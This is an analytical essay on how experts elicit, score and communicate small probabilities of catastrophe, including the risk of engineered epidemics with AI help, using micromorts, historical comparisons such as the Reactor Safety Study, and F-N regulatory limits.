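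Craig Fox and Robert Clemen demonstrated the effect in five studies published in 2005. They proposed that people start by dividing probability equally among the options, then adjust too little for what they know. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis, whose field includes eliciting probabilities, showed it.

A simple model of the bias is

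stated probability = w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × belief

where n is the number of categories and w is the weight that a person gives to an even split. With five categories and a weight of only 10%, someone who believes a probability is 0.3% will state about 2.3%, more than seven times as much. Someone who believes it is 25% will state 24.5%. The same small bias that hardly affects an ordinary forecast can therefore overwhelm a forecast of a rare event.

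When there are only two categories, "it happens" and "it doesn't", splitting the probability evenly gives 50%. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in 1999 that many people also say "fifty-fifty" to mean they have no idea. Some of Lugar's respondents may have done so. If 95 people on a panel of 100 say 0.3% and five say 50% because they don't know, the mean is 2.8%, although the median stays at 0.3%. The Health and Retirement Study, a long-running US survey, has asked people who answer 50% whether they think the event is as likely to happen as not or are just unsure.

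### The Delphi study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher numbers than the 0.3% a year from the 2025 expert survey. The study ran a three-round Delphi panel with 272 AI experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic) to show how likely each level was by 2030. They did this once assuming nobody would take new measures against AI risks, and once assuming governments and organisations would take "pragmatic and cost-effective" ones. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, which included weapons and cyberattacks for 84 of the 272.

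For that category, the mean probability of catastrophic harm was 21% without new measures (95% interval 15.1% to 27.5%) and 12% with them. Even with the measures, none of the 24 risks fell below 5%. These risks include exposure to toxic content and AI systems that work less well for some groups of people.

| | 2025 expert survey | Delphi study, weapons and cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in one year | 0.3% | 4.6%; with new measures 2.5% |
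| Chance in five years | 1.5% | 21%; with new measures 12% |
| Harm | A human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths | More than 1 million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage of other kinds |
| Average | Median | Mean |

Over the same five years, the Delphi figure is 14 times as high without new measures and eight times as high with them.

The definition of harm must explain some of the gap. Besides deaths and financial losses, Saeri and colleagues counted the collapse of democracy around the world, a total surveillance state and the loss of power across several countries as catastrophic. Their weapons category covers cyberattacks and states' use of autonomous weapons, so a major war could count. A cyberattack that caused $100 billion in losses but killed nobody would count too. These extra ways to qualify can only raise the probability, but the Delphi threshold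 for deaths is ten times the survey's, which should lower it. Nobody asked the panel separately about deaths from biological weapons, so the size of either effect is unknown.

Using means rather than medians probably widens the gap. If three-quarters of a panel said 5% and a quarter said 69%, the mean would be 21% and the median 5%. Saeri and colleagues reported means, and noted that experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. Their data are public, so an analyst could calculate the medians and settle this point.

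The five-level scale is a plausible cause, but nobody has tested this on this panel. An even split over five levels puts 20% on "catastrophic". In the simple model above, an expert who gave a quarter of the weight to an even split would state 5% even if they believed catastrophe was impossible. This might explain why no risk fell below 5%. But the scale can't fully explain a mean of 21%, because a pull towards 20% can't lift an answer above 20%. At least some experts must have gone higher for other reasons. The experts also gave different answers for different risks and for the two scenarios, which they would not have done if they had only split their points evenly.

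Selection may also have affected the estimates, though this too is conjecture. Some of the panel volunteered through a public form, and people who worry about AI may be more willing to complete three rounds of questions about its dangers. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this and add that their experts had no track record as forecasters.

Adding up the experts' probabilities helps check whether they are consistent. If each of 24 risks has at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even with new measures, the expected number of catastrophic outcomes is at least 1.2. This holds whether or not the risks are linked, although a single disaster might count under several headings. Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to infer a high chance of at least one catastrophe, because they didn't ask the panel for that probability and the outcomes are probably correlated. Asking for it would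 have shown whether the experts accepted what their separate answers implied.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* used the figures in an article about AI leaders' fear of "a killer pathogen". It reported a 12% chance of catastrophe from AI's dangerous capabilities and "another 12%" from AI-enabled weapons, rising above 20% without mitigation. Axios reported the numbers accurately, gave the date and said such a pathogen wasn't a likely scenario. But it defined a catastrophe as more than 1 million deaths or $100 billion in damage, leaving out the harms to democracy, rights and privacy. The word "another" could also lead readers to add the two figures, although Saeri and colleagues say AI help with a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both categories. In an article about pathogens, many readers would take 12% as the chance of an AI-made plague by 2030, which the panel never estimated.

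### Why accuracy scores don't settle it

The obvious way to choose between question formats is to see which produces more accurate forecasts. For rare events, the usual scores make this difficult. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, discuss the two most common:

Brier score = (p − y)²

logarithmic score = y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)

Here p is the forecast, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower Brier score is better, and so is a lower logarithmic score once we reverse its sign.

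Suppose one forecaster gives 0.1% and another gives 1% on each of 100 questions. These are their total scores, using natural logarithms:

| | Always says 0.1% | Always says 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier, no events | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Brier, one event | 0.998 | 0.990 |
| Logarithmic (sign reversed), no events | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Logarithmic (sign reversed), one event | 7.0 | 5.6 |

If one event happens, the forecaster who said 1% was right about the frequency and the other was wrong by a factor of ten, yet their Brier scores differ by less than 1%. Their logarithmic scores differ by about a fifth, because the logarithmic score depends on the ratio between probabilities as well as the gap between them. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for forecasting 0.1% when the true chance is 1% is about 70% as large as the penalty for forecasting 50% when the true chance is 60%. The first error adds almost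 nothing to the Brier score.

However, the logarithmic score can't make up for a lack of events. If the true chance is 1% on every question, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 events happens. In that case, the forecaster who said 0.1% wins on both scores.

A mixed set of questions hides skill at rare events even more. Paleka and colleagues consider 50 questions with a 50% base rate and 50 with a 5% base rate. Someone who predicts every rare event perfectly but can only say 50% on the other questions gets an average Brier score of 0.125. Someone who knows only the base rate for the rare events but is moderately good at the other questions gets a lower score, about 0.1, and so appears to be the better forecaster. Evidence that training improves forecasting has a similar limitation. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *Developing expert political judgment* that less than an hour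 of instruction improved Brier scores by 6–11% in geopolitical tournaments, but that improvement could come entirely from questions with probabilities nowhere near 1%.

Mistakes in recording outcomes also matter more when events are rare. If the true probability is 0.3% and the organisers record 1% of outcomes wrongly, they will record about 1.3% of questions as "yes". A forecaster who says 1.3% will then score better on average than one who gives the correct 0.3%.

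*Improving judgments of existential risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) suggests measuring more than forecasters' accuracy, including how well they predict one another's judgements. In the 2022 tournament, the forecasters who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe. That is weak evidence that the lower figures are correct, since someone can predict a group's opinions well even when the whole group is wrong.

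Testing question formats on rare events with known frequencies is more promising. Researchers can ask people in different formats for the chance that an American dies from a bee sting, then see which format produces answers closest to death records. Karger said in 2024 that an early experiment of this kind, with a few hundred people, had found some formats more accurate than others, but that he did not know whether the result would hold up. Even a format that works for bee stings might fail for engineered epidemics, because people have no death records to draw on.

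### A checklist for eliciting small probabilities

1. Define the event, the period and the assumptions about AI and safeguards in the question itself. If deaths are what matters, ask about deaths alone.
2. Have respondents practise on rare events with known frequencies, and show them how far off they were. Keep these results, because they are the only direct check on how each person handles small numbers.
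3. Ask for both a percentage and a "1 in X" figure, with a random half of the panel answering in each format first. Show people any mismatch and let them correct it. Someone who has written both 1% and 1 in a million needs to decide which they meant.
4. Choose examples that run from common events to ones much rarer than any plausible answer. Give a random part of the panel no examples, to measure their effect.
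5. Avoid making people divide points among a few levels of severity. If the study needs levels, give random halves of the panel different divisions and compare the totals for the same harm.
6. Allow "don't know" as an answer, and ask anyone who says 50% whether they mean it as a probability.
7. Ask about the whole risk as well as its parts. Show respondents what their separate answers add up to before they settle on a final figure.
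8. Publish the exact wording, the individual answers without names, and both the median and the mean. If different formats gave different results, report each one instead of averaging them into a single number.

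## Comparing the estimate with everyday causes of death

Few people have a feel for whether 2,000 expected deaths a year is a lot for the whole world. Setting the figure beside road crashes or influenza can help, provided both describe the same people over the same length of time. The conversion takes five steps:

1. Choose one population and one period, such as everyone in the world for one year.
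2. Turn each risk into expected deaths. For an accident, use the yearly count. For a catastrophe, multiply its annual probability by the average death toll.
3. Divide by the population in millions. The result is in micromorts, or one-in-a-million chances of dying, per person per year.
4. Convert the low and high ends of the estimate as well as the middle.
5. Repeat the calculation for the part of the risk that AI adds.

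One micromort for each of the world's 8.2 billion people equals 8,200 deaths. Righetti's median estimates for epidemics started by lone attackers are 2,000 deaths a year at baseline and 14,000 with AI help, or 0.24 and 1.7 micromorts per person a year.

### The micromort and its alternatives

Ronald Howard, a Stanford engineer who pioneered decision analysis, invented the micromort because he wanted a better way to discuss small probabilities. Scientific American's *The Creepy Calculus of Measuring Death Risk* dates it to 1980, though other accounts say the 1970s. In a 1989 passage quoted by Portable Press, Howard wrote that many people seem to think a probability below 1 in 100 is too small to worry about.

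Micromorts express small fractions as ordinary numbers. For example, a general anaesthetic kills about one patient in 100,000, which is 10 micromorts per operation, according to *Understanding uncertainty*, an article in the mathematics magazine Plus (Spiegelhalter and Pearson, 2010). Running a marathon carries a risk of about seven micromorts, according to Scientific American. These risks are per operation and per race, so anyone comparing them with an annual risk also has to say how many operations or races there are in a year.

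Lifetime risk is the sum of the annual risks over, say, 70 years. The world average for road crashes, 145 micromorts a year, gives a lifetime risk of about 1 in 100. Righetti's baseline gives about 1 in 60,000, and his estimate with AI help gives about 1 in 8,400. Lifetime figures are easier to picture, but Righetti's two depend on the annual risk staying the same for 70 years, which nobody can predict for AI.

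Lost life expectancy also reflects how young the victims are. For someone with 40 years left to live, one micromort shortens life by an average of 21 minutes. A year of road risk then shortens it by about two days, Righetti's baseline by five minutes, and his estimate with AI help by 36 minutes. The choice of measure can change how causes of death rank. Influenza and homicide kill similar numbers of people worldwide, but if the average influenza victim would have lived another 10 years and the average murder victim another 45, homicide takes more than four times as many years of life. Nobody knows in advance how old the victims of an engineered epidemic would be.

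A related unit, the microlife, is half an hour of life expectancy. It is better suited to habits that shorten life gradually, such as smoking, than to sudden deaths.

### The ranking at the median

The table uses a world population of 8.2 billion. The figures for road crashes and drowning are World Health Organization (WHO) estimates for 2021, and the homicide figure is a United Nations estimate for the same year. The influenza figure comes from *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) and is the midpoint of the WHO's range of 290,000 to 650,000. The rabies figure is also from the WHO.

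| Cause of death, worldwide | Deaths a year | Micromorts per person a year |
|---|---|---|
| Road crashes | 1,190,000 | 145 |
| Seasonal influenza | 470,000 | 57 |
| Homicide | 458,000 | 56 |
| Drowning | 300,000 | 37 |
| Rabies | 59,000 | 7.2 |
| Lone-attacker epidemics, with AI help (median) | 14,000 | 1.7 |
| Lone-attacker epidemics, baseline (median) | 2,000 | 0.24 |

Lightning is missing because there is no reliable worldwide count. In the United States it kills about 28 people a year, according to Nugent and colleagues, or 0.09 micromorts per person. The worldwide rate is probably higher, since people who work outdoors are more exposed. Under Righetti's baseline, if epidemic deaths were spread evenly around the world, an average American's risk of dying in an epidemic would be nearly three times their risk of dying from lightning.

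Officials estimate road deaths from police and health records, and the total changes little from year to year. The figures in the last two rows, however, come entirely from a model, and in most years the actual number of deaths would be zero.

### How the ranking changes across the range

Righetti's credible intervals are wide enough to change how his estimates rank against several everyday causes of death. The next table converts them to micromorts and includes his more severe scenario, in which AI helps at an additional step and the epidemic is worse. The means come from the same fitting method as before, not from Righetti.

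| Micromorts per person a year | Low end (5%) | Median | Mean | High end (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.02 | 0.24 | about 1 | 4.3 |
| With AI help | 0.15 | 1.7 | about 7 | 37 |
| More severe scenario | 0.4 | 6 | about 30 | 120 |

The risk with AI help is between a little more than the American risk of death from lightning and the risk of death from drowning. The more severe scenario reaches 120 micromorts, twice the figure for influenza or homicide. None of the three estimates reaches the risk from road crashes, even at the high end, but the intervals don't account for the possibility that the model itself is wrong.

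Comparisons with accident statistics should use the mean, because a yearly count of road deaths approximates a long-run mean. The mean puts the risk with AI help at about the same level as rabies, while the median puts it at a quarter of that. A reader who sees only "1.7 micromorts" would rank the risks correctly but badly misjudge the size of the gap between them.

Righetti's reviewers gave an even wider range for the baseline, which assumes no help from new AI. Their median was also 2,000 deaths, but their interval ran from 100 to 68,000, or from 0.01 to 8.3 micromorts. The top of that range is slightly above the figure for rabies.

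### The risk that AI adds

A company deciding whether to release a model, or a government deciding whether to require a safeguard, mainly needs to know how much risk AI adds. The difference between Righetti's medians is 12,000 deaths a year, or 1.5 micromorts, which is about 1% of the world's road deaths. The difference between the means is 50,000 to 70,000 deaths a year. On these figures, a safeguard that removed all the added risk would prevent as many deaths on average as a 4–6% cut in road deaths worldwide.

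The reviewers' medians imply a lower risk. The whole group's median implies 6,000 added deaths, or 0.7 micromorts, and the six subject experts' median implies 2,000, or 0.2 micromorts. Whether the risk is larger or smaller than some minor hazards could therefore depend on whose estimate the analyst uses.

To get a range for the added risk, the analyst should subtract the baseline from the figure with AI within each run of the simulation, then report the spread of the differences. Subtracting the ends of the two intervals would be wrong because a high estimate of how often people attempt attacks, for example, raises both figures. Subtracting the two means gives the mean added risk, but the same need not be true of medians.

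### What 0.3% a year amounts to

The 2025 expert survey's 0.3% annual chance of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths implies at least 300 expected deaths a year. That is 0.04 micromorts per person, less than half an American's risk from lightning. At the same probability, an epidemic that would kill 2.5 million people on average, as in Righetti's model, implies 7,500 expected deaths a year, or 0.9 micromorts per person, which is ten times the lightning risk.

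At a probability of 0.3% a year, the average epidemic would have to kill about 400 million people, or one person in twenty, for the expected yearly deaths to equal those on the roads. An epidemic that killed 2.5 million people would still be serious in the year it happened, with an average risk of 305 micromorts for everyone alive, twice the yearly risk from road crashes. The expected yearly deaths are low because an epidemic would happen only about once in 333 years on average.

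The average also depends heavily on outcomes that nobody can estimate well. Suppose that 99 of every 100 such epidemics kill an average of 2.5 million people and the hundredth kills 400 million. The average across all 100 is then about 6.5 million, and expected deaths rise from 7,500 to about 19,400 a year. Two experts could agree on the 0.3% and still rank the risk quite differently if only one of them thinks this worst case is plausible.

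The survey's estimate is 1.5% for a world where AI has the stated capabilities. With an average toll of 2.5 million deaths, that gives 37,500 expected deaths, or 4.6 micromorts per person. AI would account for 30,000 of those deaths, or 3.7 micromorts. The later panel's estimate of 0.3% gives little support for an increase this large.

### Asteroids and ordinary accidents

The best-known comparison of this kind appeared in *Nature* in 1994. The planetary scientists Clark Chapman and David Morrison compared the chance of dying in an asteroid or comet impact with the chances of dying in various accidents. A companion chapter, *The Impact Hazard* (Morrison, Chapman and Slovic, 1993), gives the calculations.

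They estimated that an impact large enough to destroy harvests around the world happens about twice in a million years, and assumed it would kill 1.5 billion people. That comes to 3,000 deaths a year, or about half a micromort per person. Tsunamis from smaller impacts might add hundreds more deaths a year. Over a lifetime, the combined risk is about 1 in 20,000.

The 1994 table gives Americans' lifetime odds of dying from various causes. The version reprinted in The Planetary Society's *Sizing Up the Threat from Near-Earth Objects (NEOs)* includes 1 in 100 for a motor vehicle accident, 1 in 20,000 for a passenger aircraft crash, 1 in 30,000 for a flood and 1 in 60,000 for a tornado. It puts an impact at 1 in 40,000, half the 1 in 20,000 risk in the companion chapter. Ball's *Beware bolts from the blue*, a press report from the time, says an impact was as likely to kill someone as an aeroplane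 crash, which is consistent with the chapter's figure. Which figure is used determines whether asteroids rank above or below floods.

Morrison and colleagues' own range was even wider, from 1 in 5,000 (level with electrocution in the table) to 1 in 100,000 (level with venomous bites and stings). A ranked list that gives the estimate a single position doesn't show this range.

The comparison was otherwise well matched, because every figure was one person's lifetime chance of dying from a particular cause. Its main weakness was that it used American accident rates. Floods killed an average of 142 Americans a year from 1966 to 1989, but Morrison and colleagues also counted eight natural disasters between 1900 and 1985 that killed at least 100,000 people each, all in Asia. Floods and earthquakes would have ranked much higher in a table for the whole world.

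The asteroid estimate later fell sharply. Chapman (2004), in *The hazard of near-Earth asteroid impacts on earth*, expected average deaths to drop to about 150 a year once astronomers had ruled out near-term impacts by 90% of the most dangerous asteroids. A 90% cut would only reduce 3,000 deaths a year to 300, so other revisions must have contributed. Slate's *I recently wrote about the odds of getting hit by a meteorite* (2008) gave a lifetime risk of 1 in 700,000, about 35 times lower than the estimate from the 1990s. Much of the original figure reflected ignorance about where the asteroids were, which a survey could reduce. An estimate of AI risk may also change a great deal as evidence comes in, so any comparison should give the date of the estimate.

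Nugent and colleagues updated the asteroid comparison in 2025, but they compared the chance of an impact anywhere on Earth with the chance of a particular person being struck by lightning. They simulated the orbits of five million objects for 150 years, and three hit the Earth. Scaled to the estimated number of real asteroids at least 140 metres across, this gives one impact about every 11,000 years. They concluded that such an impact is more likely than the lightning strike. It is about 100 times more likely, but it might kill nobody if it happened in a remote ocean.

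Nugent and colleagues made this choice openly, arguing that an impact would be a historic event that affected people everywhere, and that many people want to know whether one will happen in their lifetime. That is a reasonable question, but the answer is a poor guide to anyone's chance of dying. Similarly, one could truthfully say that a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths is 28 times as likely in a given year as a given American dying in a car crash. Most readers would take this to mean that the epidemic is more likely to kill them, but by the figures above it is over 100 times less likely to.

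### Extinction and car crashes

*Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016) claimed that a typical person was over five times more likely to die in a human extinction event than in a car crash. The Global Challenges Foundation published the report, which was written mainly by researchers at the Global Priorities Project in Oxford. The comparison assumed a 0.1% annual chance of human extinction, a figure taken from the Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change.

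The Stern Review assumed a 0.1% annual chance of human extinction to set the rate at which it discounted the welfare of future generations. Its economists thought the only good reason to give that welfare less weight was that those generations might never exist. The assumption implies a 9.5% chance of extinction within a century, but nobody had derived it from evidence about wars, diseases or asteroids.

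*Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016), an essay by a risk-communication specialist, traces how the number was then reported. The main text of the report said that the Stern Review "suggested" a 0.1% chance, but a full-page quotation in the same report called it an "estimate", with the condition "if this estimate is correct". On 29 April, *The Atlantic* published an article about the comparison that left out the condition. Geier (2016) repeated the comparison in *Fortune* on 4 May, under a headline that began "Don't Worry About Car Crashes".

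By then the claim was about Americans. Geier gave their chance of dying in a car crash as 1 in 9,395 a year, or 1 in 120 over a lifetime, which he converted to 1.2% instead of the correct 0.8%. With the American rate, extinction comes out about nine times as likely as a fatal crash. The report's "more than five times" fits the higher worldwide rate of road deaths, so the two versions probably used different populations.

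A critic on Tumblr pointed out where the 0.1% had come from. The report's authors accepted the main criticism, published a correction that linked to it, and had *The Atlantic* amend its article. But the magazine's correction misstated the assumed probability as .01, which is ten times too high. Cook (2016) noted in *The end is nigh!* that the authors had to qualify their most startling statistic within days of issuing the report.

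The conversion was correct. Extinction kills everyone, so a 0.1% annual chance of extinction gives each person a 0.1% annual chance of dying from it, or 1,000 micromorts a year. If a catastrophe kills only some people, the individual risk is lower than the chance of the catastrophe. An epidemic that kills 2.5 million people kills about one person in 3,300, so the individual risk is about 1/3,300 of the chance of the epidemic. To catch the 2016 error, someone had to look up the source and see what the number was for, because the arithmetic was right.

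### Common errors

Comparing risks over different periods can greatly exaggerate the gap between them. Righetti's median estimate with AI help is 1.7 micromorts a year, or an annual risk of about 1 in 590,000. That looks about 6,000 times smaller than the 1 in 100 lifetime risk of dying on the road, but it is 85 times smaller when both risks are measured over the same period.

Comparing a world figure with a national one has a similar effect. Lightning kills 28 Americans each year. Righetti's baseline of 2,000 deaths is about 70 times that number, but it covers the whole world, so the ratio per person is less than three. Dividing a world total evenly among countries is only an approximation, since an epidemic would probably kill more people where medical care is poor.

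A conditional estimate can't stand beside an unconditional one without an adjustment. Road deaths happen under the conditions that exist now, while Righetti's 14,000 applies only if AI reaches certain capabilities and nobody adds safeguards. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 25% chance of that situation next year and a 75% chance of the baseline. Using the means, the expected deaths are

0.25 × 58,000 + 0.75 × 9,000 ≈ 21,000

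or about 2.6 micromorts per person. The 25% is only an illustration, but an analyst who quotes the conditional figure alone is implicitly using 100%. Journalists made this mistake in 2004, when a US health economist put hypothetical assumptions about an influenza pandemic into a computer model. It produced a figure of 2 million to 7.4 million deaths, and *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* recounts how the media widely reported this as the government's prediction.

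Comparing a worst case with an average can make a rare risk look larger than a common one. An epidemic at the top of Righetti's range would kill 10 million people, more than eight times as many as die on the roads in a year. But his model of the risk with AI help gives about a 0.05% annual chance of an epidemic at least that large, or roughly one every 1,900 years. At the present rate, road crashes would kill more than two billion people in that time.

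## What average deaths leave out, and how limits on catastrophic risk are set

A hazard that kills 2,500 people every year has the same expected annual deaths as one that kills 2.5 million people once in a thousand years. The two would rank equally in a table of micromorts, but a government might reasonably spend more to prevent the second.

The total harm can depend on how fast the deaths come. An epidemic can fill the hospitals, and then people die of heart attacks and cancers that doctors would normally have treated. An average toll that counts only deaths from the disease leaves out these deaths, lasting illness among survivors, and damage to an economy that may take decades to recover. Road crashes cause much less of this additional harm, because hospitals and employers have adapted to a steady number of them.

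The chance of an AI-assisted attack may also be rising, so this year's average may be a poor guide to the next five.

An analyst can correct for most of these omissions and still use expected deaths. If crowded hospitals raise an epidemic's death toll by 20%, its expected deaths also rise by 20%. The right approach is less clear when a few enormous events dominate the average, or when the harm is permanent.

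### The case against comparing epidemics with accidents

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis and colleagues calculated that, in 17 of 24 badly affected places, a person under 65 had the same average daily risk of dying from the disease as from driving 13 to 101 miles a day. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) replied in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* that car accidents are not contagious. The national total of road deaths stays close to its average because one crash does not cause thousands more, whereas deaths from the disease can multiply because one infection can lead to many others. If a thousand more people than usual have died, the cause is almost certainly the disease rather than driving.

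The objection is right about total deaths, but the comparison can still be correct for one person. Someone under 65 could face the same risk from the virus as from a commute, even though only the virus could kill a million people. A government has to plan for the possibility of a million deaths, and even the individual should consider whom they might infect. The objection applies less to Righetti's estimates than to the driving comparison, because his average of 2.5 million deaths already includes the spread of the disease.

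Taleb and colleagues also object to relying on the average because, for heavy-tailed quantities, it can take an enormous number of observations to become reliable. In their example, a fifth of the cases account for four-fifths of the total, and the average would need about 100 trillion observations to be as reliable as an average of 30 observations from a bell curve. Cirillo and Taleb's historical record has 72 epidemics, and they found a heavier tail than the one in this example.

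Small errors about how fast a disease spreads also grow into large errors about deaths. Suppose an outbreak starts with one case and grows for 60 days at a rate r, so that

cases = e^(60r)

Growth of 15% a day leads to about 8,100 cases. If the rate is equally likely to be 10% or 20%, the average rate is still 15%, but the outcome is either about 400 or about 163,000 cases. The average of those two outcomes is about 82,000, ten times 8,100. Uncertainty about the growth rate therefore raises the expected toll.

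This is a good argument against relying on a single central forecast, but it doesn't make expected deaths meaningless. The true average is finite, as Cirillo and Taleb recognised in their own correction. Taleb and colleagues go too far when they call forecasts of yes-or-no events essentially useless for managing risk. A 0.3% chance of more than 100,000 deaths leaves out how much worse the epidemic could be, but an estimator can also give the chances of more than 1 million and more than 10 million deaths.

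Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb argued in *Systemic risk of pandemic via novel pathogens* (26 January 2020) that ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails when a risk could end in "ruin", meaning a loss from which there is no recovery. They recommended restricting travel early, before anyone knew how dangerous the new coronavirus was. Repeating even a very small risk of ruin for long enough makes ruin almost certain. If humanity faces a constant extinction risk of 0.01% a year, its chance of surviving is 37% over 10,000 years and about 0.005% over 100,000 years.

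That conclusion depends on the risk staying constant. If it started at 0.01% and fell by a hundredth of its value every year, the chance that extinction ever happened would be only about 1%. An epidemic that killed 2.5 million people would be a disaster but not ruin, since humanity has recovered from much worse. The ruin argument therefore applies only to the most extreme epidemics, and an analyst needs a separate estimate of how likely those are. Taleb and colleagues restrict the argument to a small class of hazards that spread and threaten a whole system.

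### The case for testing terrorism like other hazards

The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart have long argued that governments should judge terrorism by the same tests of risk and cost as other dangers. They calculated that terrorists in the United States killed about one American in 3.5 million each year between 1970 and 2007, an annual risk of 0.3 micromorts. Safety regulators often treat a risk below one micromort a year as acceptable.

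*Terror, Security, and Money* (2011) examined whether the extra $75 billion a year that the United States was spending on domestic security after September 11 was justified. It estimated that, to justify its cost, the spending would have had to stop more than four attacks a day on the scale of the car bomb that failed to explode in Times Square in 2010. Officials who consider only how terrible an attack would be, and not how likely it is or how much a measure would reduce the risk, can spend money that would save more lives elsewhere.

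The argument is strongest for bombings and shootings, where there are many past cases and the damage from one attack is limited. It is weaker for engineered epidemics, because the historical death rate includes no such epidemics and predates capable AI.

These problems weaken the cost test less than they weaken the comparison of death rates, and the test doesn't always favour spending less. Based on the means fitted to Righetti's ranges, AI adds an estimated 50,000 to 70,000 deaths a year. At $3 million per death, a safeguard that prevented a tenth of them would be worth $15 billion to $21 billion a year. Taleb and colleagues' objections are a reason to test how much that value depends on the largest epidemics, and Mueller and Stewart's are a reason to ask how much of the risk the safeguard would remove.

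### The Reactor Safety Study

The best-known attempt to reassure the public with such comparisons went badly wrong. In 1972, the US Atomic Energy Commission began a study of reactor accidents, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The study took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published it as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400.

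Rasmussen's team had no meltdowns to count, so they broke accidents into steps. They used event trees to trace what could happen after a failure such as a burst pipe, as each safety system worked or failed. They used fault trees to calculate the chance that a system would fail from the failure rates of its pumps and valves and the mistakes of its operators. The team estimated one core melt per 20,000 years of operating a reactor, or a 1 in 200 chance each year of a melt among the 100 reactors expected by about 1980. They thought most melts would kill nobody outside the plant.

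The executive summary set these results beside more familiar dangers.

| Event in the United States | Chance of 1,000 or more deaths, per year |
|---|---|
| Hurricane | 1 in 25 |
| Earthquake | 1 in 50 |
| Explosion | 1 in 120 |
| Fire | 1 in 200 |
| Release of toxic gas | 1 in 1,000 |
| Aeroplane crash | 1 in 2,000 |
| Meteorite impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Accident at one of 100 nuclear reactors | 1 in 1,000,000 |

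A second table gave each person's annual chance of dying as 1 in 4,000 for motor vehicles, 1 in 2 million for lightning and 1 in 5 billion for reactor accidents.

Both tables left out most of the deaths that a large reactor accident might cause. The summary counted only people who died soon after the accident, and a footnote said this matched the data on other hazards. But radiation, unlike a hurricane, can cause cancer decades later. At a probability of one in a million per reactor per year, the team's figures imply fewer than ten early deaths but about 170 extra cancers a year, most of them over a few decades. The summary reported these cancers on a later page and compared them with the 17,000 that would occur anyway among the people exposed.

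After Congressman Morris Udall expressed misgivings about the study, the NRC appointed a review group in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method but were certain that Rasmussen's team had understated the uncertainty. The study's summary allowed for probabilities five times higher or lower than its estimates. The review group could not say how wide the range should have been, or even whether the central estimate was too high or too low.

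Their reasons included poor data, faulty statistics and inadequate treatment of common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safety systems at once. If one fire can burn the cables to two pumps, it is wrong to multiply the pumps' separate chances of failing, just as it is wrong to treat linked steps of an attack as independent. Lewis and colleagues also found the calculations so hard to follow that outside experts could not check them properly. They said the executive summary, which the public and policymakers read most, described the study's contents poorly. Lewis told the commissioners that the summary was really a public statement that reactors were safe compared with other risks.

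The NRC (1979) accepted the findings on 18 January 1979. It withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and no longer regarded the estimate of overall accident risk as reliable. Its staff could use the study's overall results in comparisons with other hazards only if they showed the wide uncertainty and mentioned how hard it is to be confident in estimates "well below the values set by experience".

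The core-melt estimate shows that a model can give a probability far lower than experience alone can support. The reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without a melt, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/200, or 1.5% a year for each reactor. The team's estimate was 0.005%, 300 times lower, and only the model supported the difference. Righetti's 0.15% baseline is 25 times lower than the 3.75% bound from 80 years without an engineered epidemic, so it also relies heavily on its model, though less than the core-melt estimate does.

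The NRC still supported wider use of such models to compare designs and find weak points, where errors in the absolute numbers matter less. Ten weeks later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, after a stuck valve let cooling water escape and operators misread the situation. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was neglecting them. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* credits the accident with restoring the study's reputation. The model was useful for finding what to fix even though its overall probability was unreliable, and the same may be true of models of AI-assisted attacks.

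### F-N curves and the British guideline

An F-N curve shows, for each number N, how often events killing N or more people are expected. Analysts usually draw it with both scales in powers of ten. A regulator can add a limit line and compare the curve with it. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a textbook chapter, defines such a line by its starting point, its slope and any cut-off beyond which an event is unacceptable or too improbable to consider.

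Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published one widely used point for such a line. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its expected frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a political decision about one place, Canvey Island, a cluster of industrial installations on the Thames. Ministers judged the remaining risk there just tolerable after Parliament had discussed the danger and the operators had made improvements.

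To extend the limit to other death tolls, an analyst has to choose a slope. A slope of −1 keeps F × N constant, so an event ten times as deadly has to be ten times as rare:

F × N = 1/5,000 × 50 = 0.01

For 100,000 deaths, the limit is 0.01/100,000, or 1 in 10 million a year. The experts put the chance of a human-caused epidemic that large at 0.3%, which is 30,000 times the limit.

Most of that factor comes from extending the line. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people also counts as one that kills at least 50, so a 0.3% chance of it is at least 15 times the original limit of 0.02%. The remaining factor of 2,000 comes from the line's slope. Some regulators have used a slope of −2, under which an event ten times as deadly must be a hundred times as rare. The limit for 100,000 deaths is then 1 in 20 billion, and 0.3% is 60 million times that limit.

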